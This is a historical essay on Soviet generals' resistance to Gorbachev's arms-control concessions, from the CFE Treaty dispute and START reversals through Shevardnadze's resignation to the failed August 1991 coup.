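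That last motive best explains the choice of method. If the officers had only wanted to save the 3,738 weapons from destruction, they could have sent them beyond the Urals with the other 57,300, and nobody could have called it a breach. Moving the divisions to the navy let them keep the weapons west of the Urals, over the treaty's limit.

The officers probably also wanted to bargain over navies, since Yazov mentioned a naval treaty to Woolsey and Soviet negotiators had raised the subject for almost two years. But the settlement did not promise naval talks, so either the General Staff had never expected them or Gorbachev overruled the General Staff. The argument also gave the officers a principle to defend, which made it harder for Soviet diplomats to dismiss their claim as cheating.

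The official history reports a third theory, that the high command wanted to stop ratification and preserve the existing military relationship with Europe. Yazov's stubbornness fits this theory, since he knew in December that the Americans would not accept his data and submitted nearly the same data in February. The successive offers fit it less well, because people who want to destroy a treaty have no reason to keep proposing compromises. Perhaps Yazov and some of his colleagues would have been glad to see the treaty fail, while Gorbachev and the diplomats were trying to save it. No document from inside the high command settles the question.

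It is unclear whether Gorbachev approved the divisions' transfer to the navy beforehand. Either his officers altered a treaty he was about to sign, or he approved the change and probably misjudged how the West would react. Either way, he let the dispute continue for six months, a serious loss of control over how his policy was carried out. The Senate report attributes the delay partly to unhappiness in the General Staff. Gorbachev had kept Akhromeyev out of the room when he gave up the Oka in April 1987, but in May 1991 he had Akhromeyev's successor deliver the concession, which made it harder for the General Staff to disown.

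### The START terms reopened

The military had already helped to reverse one set of Soviet concessions in the talks on START, the treaty to reduce strategic nuclear weapons. The hardest remaining questions concerned cruise missiles, which fly low like small unmanned aircraft and are difficult to count. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Bush Should Move Full Speed on Conventional Arms Limits, Slow on Nuclear*, Moscow had dropped its demand early in 1990 that START limit sea-launched cruise missiles, but it wanted a separate agreement banning them. Washington objected mainly that it could not verify such a ban.

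In February 1990 Baker and Shevardnadze agreed in Moscow on most of the terms for cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships. When Shevardnadze came to Washington in April, he went back on several of them, and American officials suspected that the General Staff had objected to his concessions. The two governments settled the main points again in May, in time for that month's summit.

In both cases, Soviet officers appear to have reopened terms their own diplomats had accepted. The START reversal did less harm because nobody had signed anything and the two sides resolved it within weeks. The CFE dispute arose after heads of government had signed the treaty, and in March 1991 it was the main obstacle to finishing START and to setting a date for the next summit.

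### How the dispute weakened the reassurance

The treaty should have been strong evidence of Soviet sincerity, since it required the Soviets to give up two-thirds of their tanks, guns and armoured vehicles in Europe and open the rest to foreign inspectors. Moving divisions to the navy made that evidence harder to interpret. Baker said the move raised doubts about whether the Soviets had negotiated in good faith.

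In the earlier example, the rival puts the chance that the leader is peaceful at about 86 per cent after a concession. Suppose the rival then discovers an attempt at evasion, which it would expect 60 per cent of the time under a hostile leader and 30 per cent of the time under a peaceful leader with resentful generals. The estimate falls to 75 per cent. If the rival instead blames the generals and thinks they would try the same thing under either leader, the estimate stays at 86 per cent.

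Many American officials blamed the Soviet military. This protected Gorbachev's reputation for good intentions but raised doubts about whether he could make his officers keep his promises. Those doubts were hardly less worrying for a government relying on a treaty of unlimited duration. In a related argument for having a treaty, Baker told the Senate committee that a country can reverse a unilateral cut on its own, whereas the other signatories can verify a binding cut and hold the country to it.

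American sceptics cited both the transfers and the resubordination. A week before the signing, Jay Kosminsky of the Heritage Foundation urged Bush, in *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control*, not to sign without a binding Soviet promise to destroy the weapons beyond the Urals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Debate on the Resolution of Ratification* includes a speech from a year later in which one senator proposed that the treaty should not bind the United States until the president certified that the Soviet Union was not violating it.

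The Senate Foreign Relations Committee still recommended the treaty in November 1991, when the Soviet Union was falling apart. Gorbachev had accepted one of the most unequal arms agreements of the century, and the senators approved it largely because they did not need to trust him. The inspections impressed the committee, but it wrote that it was convinced, despite the uncertainty in Moscow, because the United States would not have to make any reductions.

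## Charges of selling out to the West, 1989–1991

Officers who criticised the loss of the Oka at party meetings in 1987 were threatened with party discipline, but in June 1990 a serving general told a party congress that further one-sided disarmament would be a crime and kept his command. Gorbachev's own reforms had made such open criticism possible. The partly free elections of March 1989 put dozens of officers into a new parliament, television broadcast its sessions, and newspapers could print more of what the leadership disliked. Critics used this freedom to accuse Gorbachev and his allies of abandoning Eastern Europe, letting a united Germany into NATO, giving up weapons for nothing in return and serving foreign interests.

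### How the complaints became public

The generals disliked the freer press at first but later learned to use it. Seo (1993), in *Reform Debate Between the High Command and Various Civilian Authorities*, a doctoral thesis on the army's quarrels with its civilian critics, dates this change to the summer of 1989, when journalists were writing about bullying in the barracks and the cost of the army. On 6 July *Red Star* published a memorandum in which party and military officials warned editors against portraying the armed forces too negatively. Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, disclosed that state television now had a department staffed entirely by officers to present the military's side.

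In February 1990 Moiseyev criticised the party leadership in *Red Star* because its draft programme for the coming 28th Party Congress devoted only one sentence to soldiers' living conditions. He wrote that the withdrawals from Czechoslovakia and Hungary alone would bring home more than 35,000 officers and 30,000 families, including 19,000 children, who would need housing. Yazov and Akhromeyev shared his view. The complaint was hard to dismiss because even officers who accepted the withdrawals could object to the lack of housing.

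General Albert Makashov, commander of the Volga-Urals Military District, was much ruder. In March he called Gorbachev a pacifist and a dilettante who needed a three-month remedial course at the General Staff Academy. *Who Gave You the Right to Mock a Great Power* (Nichols, 2005) reviews a long study of the Soviet collapse by the historian Mark Kramer, who thinks this attack "loosened the floodgates". Open condemnations of Gorbachev's policies soon appeared in *Pravda* and *Red Star*.

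### Germany

Germany aroused the strongest feelings, since more than 20 million Soviet citizens had died after the Nazi invasion of 1941. In late 1989, after the Berlin Wall opened, Gorbachev still said reunification was not on the agenda. On 26 January 1990 he met a small group in his office to discuss how to manage it. The Wilson Center's *Discussion of the German Question at a Private Meeting* (1990) lists Akhromeyev, Shevardnadze, Yakovlev and the KGB head, Vladimir Kryuchkov, among those present. It does not list Ligachev, although he was a full member of the Politburo.

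Eleven days later, on 6 February, Ligachev took the question to a Central Committee plenum that was debating Gorbachev's political reforms, including his plan to give up the party's guaranteed monopoly of power. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ligachev Sees Peril in a United Germany* (1990), Ligachev warned that West Germany was about to absorb East Germany and that a Germany with great economic and military potential was "looming on the horizon again". He called for international efforts to prevent "another Munich", referring to the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. He also wanted the Soviet parliament to debate the matter, which would have made it harder for Gorbachev to settle it in private. Vladimir Brovikov, the ambassador to Poland, told the same plenum that the reforms were ruining a great power while the West applauded.

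Some in the West shared Ligachev's fear of a united Germany. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's archive entry for the British embassy's report on the plenum, *UKE Moscow telegram 201 to FCO*, quotes Thatcher's private secretary, Charles Powell, as commenting, "Ligachev's views, on Germany at least, seem sound!"

Gorbachev at first opposed NATO membership for a united Germany, and many officers wanted the country to be neutral. At the Washington summit on 31 May, he accepted that the Germans could choose their own alliance, and on 16 July he and Kohl announced that a united Germany could belong to NATO. The 28th Party Congress had closed three days earlier, so whether or not Gorbachev planned it that way, the delegates had no chance to vote on the agreement.

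In return, Gorbachev got agreement that Soviet troops could stay in eastern Germany until 1994 and that Germany would limit its forces to 370,000, although Seo records that Moscow had wanted 200,000 to 250,000. Germany also provided a credit of 5 billion marks and in September promised about 12 billion more towards the troops' stay and return, over half of it for housing. The money addressed the officers' most practical complaint, but it also let hardliners say that Gorbachev had sold the country's main gain from the war.

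Kramer thinks Gorbachev showed strength by settling German unification quickly, before his opponents could obstruct it. Nichols replies that Gorbachev was merely accepting what he could not prevent. Nichols is right that Gorbachev could not prevent unification, since East German voters had backed it decisively in March and only force could have stopped it. But Gorbachev still had several hundred thousand soldiers in East Germany, and the Soviet Union had a legal say in Germany's future as one of the four victors of 1945. He could have delayed a settlement for a long time, though this would have lost him a lot of money and goodwill. He therefore had a real choice about the terms, and his critics were attacking that choice.

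### "Who lost Eastern Europe?"

By the spring of 1990 the communist governments of Eastern Europe had lost their monopoly of power, and Moscow had agreed to withdraw its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by July 1991. The argument over who was to blame for these losses dominated the founding congress of the Russian Communist Party, a new and mostly conservative branch of the Soviet party, which met from 19 to 23 June 1990.

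Makashov gave the best-known speech. He told the delegates that the army was being driven without a fight out of countries it had freed from fascism, while "learned peacocks" crowed that nobody was going to attack. The peacocks were the civilian analysts who had encroached on the General Staff's territory. He said that continuing to disarm unilaterally, with the world as it was, would be stupid or criminal. Seo notes that Makashov did not name Gorbachev. Colonel Nikolai Petrushenko, a political officer and member of parliament, did name him, and said that his arms concessions had wrought havoc in the officer corps.

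Shevardnadze answered that such people wanted a witch hunt like the one Senator Joseph McCarthy had led against supposed communists in the United States. He said they regarded Eastern Europe as a trophy of war. Earlier that year he had told Ligachev that the region had become explosive because Moscow had imposed leaders to suit itself.

The quarrel resumed at the 28th Congress in July. Ligachev charged that West Germany had swallowed East Germany, and Shevardnadze replied that international negotiations, not the congress, would settle the matter. Major General Mikulin, chief political officer of the Soviet troops in Hungary, called Gorbachev indecisive and Shevardnadze hasty. Admiral Khvatov, commander of the Pacific Fleet, said the country had no allies in the West or the East and was back where it had been in 1939. According to EUCOM, the American military command in Europe, Gorbachev shouted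 at those who thought him too soft, "Well, do you want tanks again?"

Gorbachev left the military answer to Moiseyev, who assured the delegates that the Soviet Union had a "reliable rocket shield". This was awkward for Gorbachev because he had proposed in 1986 to abolish nuclear weapons by the end of the century, yet his best reply to generals who regretted losing a buffer was that the missiles made it unnecessary. Kozyrev, by then foreign minister of the Russian republic, added that the West had no motive to attack a country where people needed coupons for sugar and queued for sausage.

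The critics also did not know how widely the leadership shared responsibility for the decision not to use force. *The Fate of the Soviet Bloc's Military Alliance*, also by Kramer, describes a memorandum that Gorbachev received on 25 March 1989, before any of the bloc's communist governments fell. The memorandum concluded that Soviet treaties did not require Moscow to rescue an ally from domestic unrest. Yazov signed it, together with Shevardnadze and Vladimir Kamentsev, chairman of the State Foreign Economic Commission. The Politburo then secretly ruled out military action, even if communist governments collapsed. Kramer argues that Gorbachev wanted the people who could remove him to be as responsible for the decision as he was.

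The officers had a stronger case about the pace of the withdrawals. Marshal Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's former commander, later said the pace "bordered on criminality", because officers came home without housing or the right to a new job. He also blamed himself and his colleagues for being too docile to insist on an orderly departure.

### Weapons for nothing, and friends abroad

Critics who said that the Soviet Union was giving up weapons without getting anything in return could point to the unequal terms of the INF Treaty and the 1988 troop cut. Civilians replied that the generals had built far too much. In a televised exchange with Akhromeyev, Georgy Arbatov said that the army had acquired 64,000 tanks, more than the rest of the world combined, and asked, "Who permitted this?" Akhromeyev avoided the question of blame and explained how the two sides' forces had developed. The army's excessive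 size was a good reason to cut it, but did not explain why Gorbachev had not first tried to trade the surplus for Western concessions.

There was much less evidence for the charge that officials were serving foreign interests. It relied mainly on the praise Gorbachev and Shevardnadze received abroad. In December 1990 Kryuchkov warned parliament that foreign intelligence services were trying to destabilise the country and that restoring order might cost blood. Two months later Valentin Pavlov, the new premier, claimed that Western banks had plotted to flood the country with rubles to overthrow Gorbachev. Neither man proved his claim. According to Nichols, Kramer found that many people in the KGB and the high command believed the West was using the changes in Eastern Europe against the Soviet Union itself. This belief allowed them to blame foreigners for separatist movements that the West had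 not supported.

### The Soyuz deputies and Shevardnadze's resignation

In parliament the attack came mainly from Soyuz ("Union"), a group deputies founded in February 1990 to prevent the country's break-up. By the end of the year it claimed more than 500 of the 2,250 members of the Congress of People's Deputies. Its best-known speakers were Petrushenko, who represented a district in Kazakhstan, and Lieutenant Colonel Viktor Alksnis, an air force engineer elected in Latvia. Journalists called them the "black colonels". In November Alksnis gave Gorbachev thirty days to restore order or face removal.

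Gorbachev conceded a good deal to such critics that winter. In early December he dismissed Vadim Bakatin, his liberal interior minister, whom Soyuz accused of weakness towards the republics. He replaced Bakatin with Boris Pugo, a former KGB chief in Latvia, and made General Boris Gromov, the last Soviet commander in Afghanistan, Pugo's deputy. Alksnis boasted that his group had got rid of the interior minister and said it was time to settle accounts with the foreign minister.

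The colonels blamed Shevardnadze for Eastern Europe, Germany and the unequal arms treaties. They also accused him of planning to send Soviet troops to the Persian Gulf, where the United States was preparing to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. He repeatedly denied this, but on 19 December deputies again called for a declaration forbidding such a move.

The next day Shevardnadze asked to speak. In *Speech to the Congress of People's Deputies, December 20, 1990*, he called the speech perhaps the shortest and most difficult of his life. He complained of the colonels' threat and asked why nobody had answered them. He said the previous day's speeches about the Gulf had exhausted his patience. Resigning in protest, he said that the reformers had gone into hiding and that a dictatorship was coming, though nobody knew who the dictator would be.

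Gorbachev told the deputies that he was hurt because his friend had not warned him, and that he had intended to propose him as vice-president. A week later, parliament elected Gennady Yanayev, a party official, to that post at Gorbachev's insistence.

The arms agreements had long made Shevardnadze a target, and officers had not forgiven him for giving up the Oka missile. But in his resignation speech he said more about the colonels' threats and his colleagues' silence than about any treaty. He had faced harsher attacks at the party congresses that summer and stayed in office. By December, however, Gorbachev had begun to appoint the kind of people Shevardnadze's critics wanted, and Shevardnadze could no longer count on his protection. Gorbachev lost his closest ally on foreign policy partly because of the concessions he was making to hardliners at home.

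### Arms control or the country's collapse

Many officers sincerely objected to the concessions. They had opposed giving up the Oka in 1987 and the unilateral cuts in 1988, when the Soviet Union was still stable and they had little to gain by complaining. The rushed withdrawals also harmed them directly.

Ligachev, by contrast, had spoken in favour of untying the INF package in February 1987, and he made Germany a public issue just when Gorbachev was asking the party to give up its monopoly of power. He probably did fear Germany, as Powell did, but it also gave him a patriotic argument against Gorbachev, whose domestic reforms he was losing the power to stop. Makashov's June speech also attacked more than foreign policy. The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *UKE Moscow telegram 1152 to FCO*, an archive entry for the British embassy's report, describes the speech as "a bitter attack on the effects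 of perestroika", Gorbachev's programme of reform.

Soyuz demanded above all that Gorbachev hold the Union together. Disunity was also a more urgent problem for the army than any treaty, because young men in several republics had stopped reporting for military service. In the spring of 1990 the call-up produced 7.5 per cent of the expected conscripts in Armenia, 27.5 per cent in Georgia and 33.6 per cent in Lithuania, though all three had supplied more than 90 per cent the previous autumn. By the autumn of 1990 the Ground Forces were short of about 400,000 men, almost as many as Gorbachev had cut from all the armed forces in 1988. Seo concludes that nationalist unrest affected plans for the army's future far more than arms control did.

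Yazov's behaviour in November 1990 supports the same conclusion. The CFE Treaty required the most unequal cuts yet, but within days of the signing he defended them in *Red Star* as natural, although by his own figures NATO would have 50 per cent more tanks than the Soviet Union. Seo suggests, explicitly as an assumption, that the high command had agreed to accept the treaty in return for Gorbachev backing its plan for military reform and taking a harder line with the republics. No document confirms this, and a defence minister would normally defend a treaty his president had just signed. Yazov also gave up little by praising the treaty, since his ministry had just listed three army divisions as part of the navy. Still, he was evidently willing to accept it as long as Gorbachev seemed ready to keep the country together.

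Officers genuinely resented the arms concessions, and politicians whose main quarrel with Gorbachev was over the party and the Union used them to attack him. In its November ultimatum, Soyuz called for order at home but did not ask him to reverse any of the concessions.

### Why the party did not vote him out

Four votes in thirteen months allow a rough measure of how much support Gorbachev had lost.

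| Date | Body and question | For Gorbachev | Against | Share against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1990 | Congress of People's Deputies elects him president | 1,329 | 495 | 27% |
| 10 July 1990 | 28th Party Congress re-elects him General Secretary | 3,411 | 1,116 | 25% |
| 17 December 1990 | Congress of People's Deputies refuses to debate a motion of no confidence | 1,288 | 426 | 25% |
| 25 April 1991 | Central Committee declines to consider his resignation | 322 | 13 | 4% |

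The shares leave out abstentions, of which there were 183 in December and 14 in April. The opposition also included people who thought Gorbachev too cautious, especially in March and July, so the hardliners alone had less than a quarter of the votes. They also had no convincing candidate. Gorbachev's only opponent in July was Teimuraz Avaliani, a little-known provincial party official, who received 501 votes. The delegates had applauded Ligachev's speeches, but more than four-fifths of them voted against him when he stood for the new post of deputy general secretary. He won 776 votes, against 3,109 for Vladimir Ivashko, the Ukrainian leader whom Gorbachev supported.

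The congress also made it harder to remove Gorbachev. It elected the General Secretary itself instead of leaving the choice to the Central Committee, so his opponents would have to reassemble thousands of delegates to dismiss him.

By then the party post was also worth less, because Gorbachev had been state president since March. Chernyaev had predicted in his diary on 1 January 1990 that Gorbachev would become president and govern without the burden of Ligachev, the Politburo and the Central Committee (*The Diary of Anatoly S. Chernyaev, 1990*, 2010). The party now needed Gorbachev more than he needed it. Members were leaving in large numbers, and Boris Yeltsin, who now led the Russian parliament, quit the party during the July congress. If its leaders then expelled Gorbachev, they would be in opposition to both men. Volgin, a historian at Moscow State University, sees the outcome of the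 congress as a compromise within the party elite, despite the harsh criticism of Gorbachev.

Nichols warns against reading the July result as a sign of real strength, because Gorbachev had tamed the party while losing control of the country. Events the following spring support this view. In April 1991 prices rose sharply, miners were on strike, and on the 23rd Gorbachev agreed with Yeltsin and eight other republican leaders to negotiate a new, looser union. The Central Committee met the next day, and speaker after speaker attacked him. On the 25th he said he would resign as General Secretary. The Politburo conferred during a break and proposed, "in the highest interests of the country", to take the matter off the agenda.

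Only thirteen members voted against the proposal. The committee had spent two days condemning Gorbachev, but if he had resigned as party leader, he would still have been president and free to side openly with Yeltsin. The threat of resignation protected him only while his opponents worked through the party. In June and July several of them appealed to parliament and the public instead. Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo, who all sat on the Central Committee, already controlled the army, the KGB and the police.

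## The coup of August 1991

In June 1991 Gorbachev's opponents tried to use parliament to take his powers. When that failed, the heads of the army, the KGB and the police helped form the State Committee, which claimed power for less than three days in August. Several of the men behind it had publicly criticised his arms concessions, but they also had more pressing reasons to act that month.

### From parliament to conspiracy

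On 17 June Valentin Pavlov, the premier, asked the Supreme Soviet for authority to issue decrees without Gorbachev's knowledge, according to Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* (1991). Yazov, Pugo and Kryuchkov supported him, and the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that they described a country on the brink of catastrophe, with enemies at home and abroad. Kryuchkov focused on the enemies abroad, telling the deputies in a closed session that Western intelligence services were cultivating "agents of influence" in Soviet politics and the economy. His main document was a KGB report from 1977, eight years before Gorbachev took office.

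Gorbachev, who now had Yeltsin's support, got parliament to refuse within days. He rebuked all four men but dismissed none, and joked to his cabinet that the coup was over. At about the same time, the mayor of Moscow told the American ambassador that a real coup was coming. When the ambassador passed on the warning, Gorbachev assumed his own ministers were not involved in the plot.

Kryuchkov had been preparing since 11 December 1990, when he asked two KGB officers to work out measures for a state of emergency. That request was not yet a plot against Gorbachev. That winter, several ministers hoped Gorbachev would declare the emergency himself.

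On 23 July the hardline newspaper *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed "A Word to the People", an open letter from writers, officials and officers. They warned that the country was disintegrating and appealed to patriots, including the army, to save it. General Valentin Varennikov, commander of the Ground Forces, and General Gromov, Pugo's deputy, both signed it, though Gromov later claimed that he had not read it. *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991), a Radio Liberty analysis from two weeks after the coup, interprets the letter as a call for the military to seize power.

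Six days later Gorbachev met Yeltsin and Nursultan Nazarbayev, the president of Kazakhstan, to discuss who would govern once the republics had signed the new Union Treaty. They talked about replacing Pavlov, Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo, and making Nazarbayev premier. The KGB had bugged the conversation, so Kryuchkov learned what they had said.

On 31 July Bush and Gorbachev signed the START treaty in Moscow. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules. The Soviet Union also had to destroy half of its heaviest missiles, a type the Americans did not have.

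Gorbachev left for his holiday house at Foros, in Crimea, on 4 August, planning to return for the signing of the Union Treaty on the 20th. According to Isakov's diary *The State Committee Begins and... Loses*, Yeltsin gave the Russian parliament the text on 12 August, when it was still a draft that nobody had debated or approved. The press published it on the 15th. On the 17th the plotters met at a KGB guesthouse in Moscow, went through the treaty and decided to declare a state of emergency from the 19th.

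### Who the plotters were

The Committee had eight members, whom Yanayev named at a press conference printed in the Los Angeles Times' *An Appeal for Soviets to Cooperate*.

| Member | Institution he led or represented | Reportedly facing dismissal on 29 July |
|---|---|---|
| Gennady Yanayev | Vice-presidency; claimed to be acting president | No |
| Valentin Pavlov | Cabinet of Ministers, as premier | Yes |
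| Vladimir Kryuchkov | KGB | Yes |
| Dmitry Yazov | Defence Ministry | Yes |
| Boris Pugo | Interior Ministry, which ran the police and internal troops | Yes |
| Oleg Baklanov | Defence Council, as first deputy chairman; also spoke for the arms industry | No |
| Vasily Starodubtsev | Peasants' Union, a body of farm managers | No |
| Alexander Tizyakov | An association of state industrial enterprises | No |

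Russian investigators later identified Kryuchkov as the chief planner. Other important participants were not on the list, including Varennikov, party secretary Oleg Shenin, and Valery Boldin, who ran Gorbachev's office. Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Supreme Soviet, helped edit the Committee's documents on the night of 18 August.

Three of the eight coup leaders came from institutions that arms agreements directly harmed. Yazov was the only one who commanded soldiers, and Baklanov and Tizyakov had both risen through factories that made missiles.

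### Three days in Moscow

At 4.32 p.m. on 18 August the plotters cut the telephone lines at Foros and Gorbachev's link to the system for authorising a nuclear launch. A few minutes later Baklanov, Boldin, Shenin and Varennikov walked in and demanded that Gorbachev declare a state of emergency or hand his powers to Yanayev. (Yazov was in Moscow, though Foye repeats a Russian deputy's claim that Yazov came too.) Gorbachev always said that he refused outright. Varennikov remembered a more ambiguous answer, in which Gorbachev swore at them and told them to do what they wanted. Witnesses at the house testified that the visitors left disappointed and nervous, which supports Gorbachev's account.

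Yanayev hesitated that night and signed the decree making himself acting president only after the others had promised to share responsibility. At six in the morning, radio and television began broadcasting the Committee's announcements, which claimed that Gorbachev was too ill to govern.

Yazov met his senior officers at the same hour. Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the air force commander who later succeeded Yazov as defence minister, described the meeting to a parliamentary hearing in February 1992. His testimony appears in *Russian Supreme Soviet Investigation of the 1991 Coup* (1996). Yazov put the armed forces on increased readiness, ordered guards for depots and state buildings, and told the officers that he wanted no bloodshed. He did not tell anyone to use weapons against civilians, either at the meeting or in his written directive. About 5,000 soldiers entered Moscow with more than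 350 tanks and 270 armoured vehicles, and airborne troops brought several hundred more vehicles.

The plotters did not arrest Yeltsin. The KGB's Alpha Group, an anti-terrorist unit, surrounded his country house early on the 19th but let him leave for the White House, the Russian parliament building. Its commander later claimed he had disobeyed an order to seize Yeltsin, but historians have questioned this. The KGB made hardly any arrests during the coup, and its methods could be almost timid. According to the National Security Archive's *Transcript of the First Extraordinary Session of the Supreme Soviet* (1991), one deputy told the Russian parliament on the 21st that two strangers had taken him from his hotel to the railway station and demanded that he buy a ticket home.

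That day Yeltsin climbed onto a tank outside the White House and called for a general strike, and state television showed this on the evening news. Viewers could compare him with Yanayev, whose hands shook at the Committee's press conference while reporters asked whether he had carried out a coup.

According to most accounts, Kryuchkov, Yazov and Pugo decided on the afternoon of the 20th to attack the White House. Their deputies planned an operation for the small hours, using Alpha and a second KGB unit, along with paratroopers, police and three tank companies. Thousands of mostly unarmed people stood around the building behind barricades. After looking at the crowd, the commanders of both KGB units warned that the attack would be a bloodbath. General Alexander Lebed, deputy commander of the airborne troops, told the defenders when to expect the attack.

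At about one in the morning on the 21st, a crowd trapped a column of infantry vehicles in an underpass nearby, and three civilians died in the clash. The special units never set out. A few hours later, the Defence Ministry's senior officers asked Yazov to leave the Committee and ordered the troops out of Moscow. Yazov and Kryuchkov flew to Crimea with several others to see Gorbachev, who refused to meet them. Gorbachev returned to Moscow that night on a plane sent by the Russian government, with Kryuchkov aboard under guard.

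### Why the soldiers came but did not shoot

The Committee failed even though Yazov commanded several million men. In *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups around the world, Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds when enough armed people believe it will. In his account, most officers want above all to end up on the winning side without fighting other soldiers, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore need to make victory look certain in the first hours, chiefly by controlling what everyone sees and hears.

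An officer may need much more confidence in a coup to back it actively than to do the minimum, such as driving a tank to Moscow and parking it. Suppose he gains G from active support if the coup succeeds and loses L if it fails, but neither gains nor loses by doing the minimum. If p is his estimate of the chance of success, active support is worthwhile only when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or when p is greater than L / (G + L). If he would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success, he needs to be more than 75 per cent sure. If he must also fire on a crowd, the loss might be nine times the gain, and he needs to be more than 90 per cent sure.

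Yeltsin tried to influence this calculation with both threats and promises. In a broadcast on 20 August, reproduced in *Eltsin Addresses the Nation* (1991), he called the plotters criminals and held Pavlov, Yazov and Pugo personally responsible. He also promised an amnesty to soldiers who changed sides. He could reach them because the Committee had failed to silence two Moscow radio stations, and his staff had fax machines. The longer he stayed free, the less likely the Committee looked to win.

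Brian Taylor, in *Politics and the Russian Army* (2003), gives more weight to what officers believed their job was. Russian and Soviet commanders had long thought that the army should not decide who ruled, and recent experience had made them more wary of acting against civilians. In January 1991 troops killed fourteen people in Vilnius, Lithuania, and Gorbachev denied giving the order. Officers concluded that politicians would send them against a crowd and then let them take the blame. The killings also show that some units would shoot at Soviet citizens if ordered to, so an aversion to violence cannot fully explain the army's conduct in August.

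The two accounts are fairly consistent. An officer who dislikes the task and expects to take the blame will wait for a clear order, and Yazov never gave one. Shaposhnikov told the hearing that Yazov had made no decision to use the army against the people. As proof, he said he had gone alone to Yazov's office, told him the army was doing wrong, and walked out alive. His testimony conflicts with the accounts in which Yazov agreed to the assault on the 20th. Perhaps Yazov let the planning go ahead without deciding to carry it out. A deputy with a military background complained at the hearing that the operation had looked like a farce, and that a Second World War veteran who had really chosen to fight would not have acted that way.

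Foye gives a similar account, based on the recollections of General Yury Yashin, a deputy defence minister. Yashin recalled that on the 21st an agitated Yazov told the generals, "I got into this," and talked about how to get out. Both witnesses had reason to make the army look good. Yashin said the order to withdraw came at about nine in the morning, supposedly before anyone could tell that the coup would fail, but by then three people were dead and the assault had not happened.

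The rest of the high command was divided. Shaposhnikov later removed thirty officers for organising meetings in support of the Committee or disciplining subordinates who opposed it: nine deputy ministers, ten commanders of military districts or fleets, eight heads of central directorates and three of lower rank. He said he had not punished anyone for obeying the order to raise readiness, since practically everyone obeyed it. A telegram to Moscow from General Makashov's military district reportedly urged firmer action against Yeltsin. In Leningrad, the district commander first set up an emergency committee but then agreed with the mayor to keep his troops out of the city.

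### The Union Treaty and the plotters' posts

The timing of the coup is the best evidence that the Union Treaty provoked it. The Committee declared the emergency one day before signing was due to begin, and the National Security Archive (2016) calls the planned signing date a key precipitator. The treaty would have given the republics more say over military matters, foreign affairs and natural resources, and eight of the fifteen had agreed to sign it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Step Back for Reforms* (1991). Once those republics had signed, the plotters would have had to fight their governments as well as Gorbachev.

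The Committee's statements support this explanation. In the announcement printed in The Christian Science Monitor's *Official Report on Gorbachev Dismissal*, the plotters declared that Union law overrode all other law throughout the country. In their appeal to the public, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Putsch Addresses the Soviet People* (1991), they accused unnamed extremists of trying to liquidate the Soviet Union and promised a nationwide discussion of the treaty, which would have postponed the signing indefinitely.

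It is harder to say whether the plotters were trying to save the country or their jobs, because the treaty threatened both. Days later, a speaker at a United Nations human rights body argued that only the plotters' own power and influence had been in danger (United Nations, 1991). The bugged conversation of 29 July supports that view, since four of the eight members had just learned that they were likely to be dismissed. But Kryuchkov had started planning for an emergency the previous December, when his post was safe, and some of the others who took part were not on the list for dismissal. The surviving plotters mostly said afterwards that they had acted to preserve the Union, which was a more flattering motive than self-interest but also fits what they had demanded in public for more than a year.

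### Economic and political disorder

Yanayev's message to foreign governments had a different emphasis. In the text printed in the Los Angeles Times' *Yanayev's Statement on Taking Power From Gorbachev* (1991), he wrote that the state of emergency was needed to save the economy from ruin and the country from hunger, and to prevent a large civil conflict. Food and medicine were in fact scarce, and fuel stocks were up to half below the country's winter needs. The plotters also promised "a merciless war against the criminal world", in Alpha History's translation, and offered city residents plots of land to grow food on.

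Disorder explains why Kryuchkov and his colleagues had wanted emergency rule since the winter and why they hoped the public would accept it. A poll on the morning of 19 August found that 23.6 per cent of Russians thought the Committee could improve living standards, while 41.9 per cent had no opinion. But disorder does not explain why they acted when they did, since the shops had been just as empty in June and no economic decision was due on 20 August. Pavlov, who proposed to rescue the economy, had been premier since January and shared responsibility for its condition.

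Shaposhnikov told the hearing that the plotters had counted on soldiers' discontent over economic hardship, poor social support and "international differences" (in the English translation), which in Soviet usage probably meant quarrels between the country's nationalities. He did not mention the arms treaties, although he had heard officers complain about them for years.

### Arms and foreign policy

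The plotters complained in their appeal that instability was undercutting Soviet influence, that some people abroad wanted to revise Soviet borders, and that others spoke of putting parts of the country under international guardianship. They named no arms treaty. In a message reported by RFE/RL (1991), Yanayev assured heads of state and the UN Secretary-General that the emergency would not affect existing treaties.

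His assurance is weak evidence on its own, because a new government in need of recognition and credits would promise to honour treaties whether it liked them or not. The domestic appeal's omission of the arms concessions is stronger evidence. The plotters needed officers to obey them, many officers hated the concessions, and attacking the INF or CFE treaties would have done the plotters little harm at home, yet they wrote about the Union, the economy and crime instead.

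Individual plotters had been much more outspoken. Foye records that in February 1991 Yazov appeared to call for rejecting the CFE Treaty, three months after defending it. Varennikov, Foye also notes, hinted in a military journal that the treaty's terms needed rethinking because the Warsaw Pact was dissolving while NATO had not responded. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Right Saw the Nation in Full Retreat* quotes a hardliner who blamed "impermissible concessions" to the West for turning the Soviet Union into a second-rate country. General Tretyak, who had warned against troop cuts in 1988, lost command of the Air Defence Forces after their leadership openly supported the coup.

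The timing gives less support to the view that arms concessions motivated the coup. The Soviet Union had finished destroying its INF missiles, and the CFE dispute had been settled since June. Gorbachev signed START only nineteen days before the emergency, but men determined to stop the treaty would probably have acted before he signed it. Lukyanov also presided over the Soviet parliament, which had not yet ratified either START or the CFE Treaty, so the plotters had an easier way to block START than a coup, but no similar way to delay the Union Treaty.

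### Akhromeyev's last days

Marshal Akhromeyev had more reason than anyone to feel aggrieved over arms control. He had negotiated for Gorbachev, lost the argument over the Oka missile and stayed on as an adviser, though Gorbachev no longer sought his advice. According to the historian Roy Medvedev, he submitted his resignation in June 1991 but received no decision. That month he told a press conference that the country was in as much danger as in 1941, and that what millions had died to defend was about to collapse.

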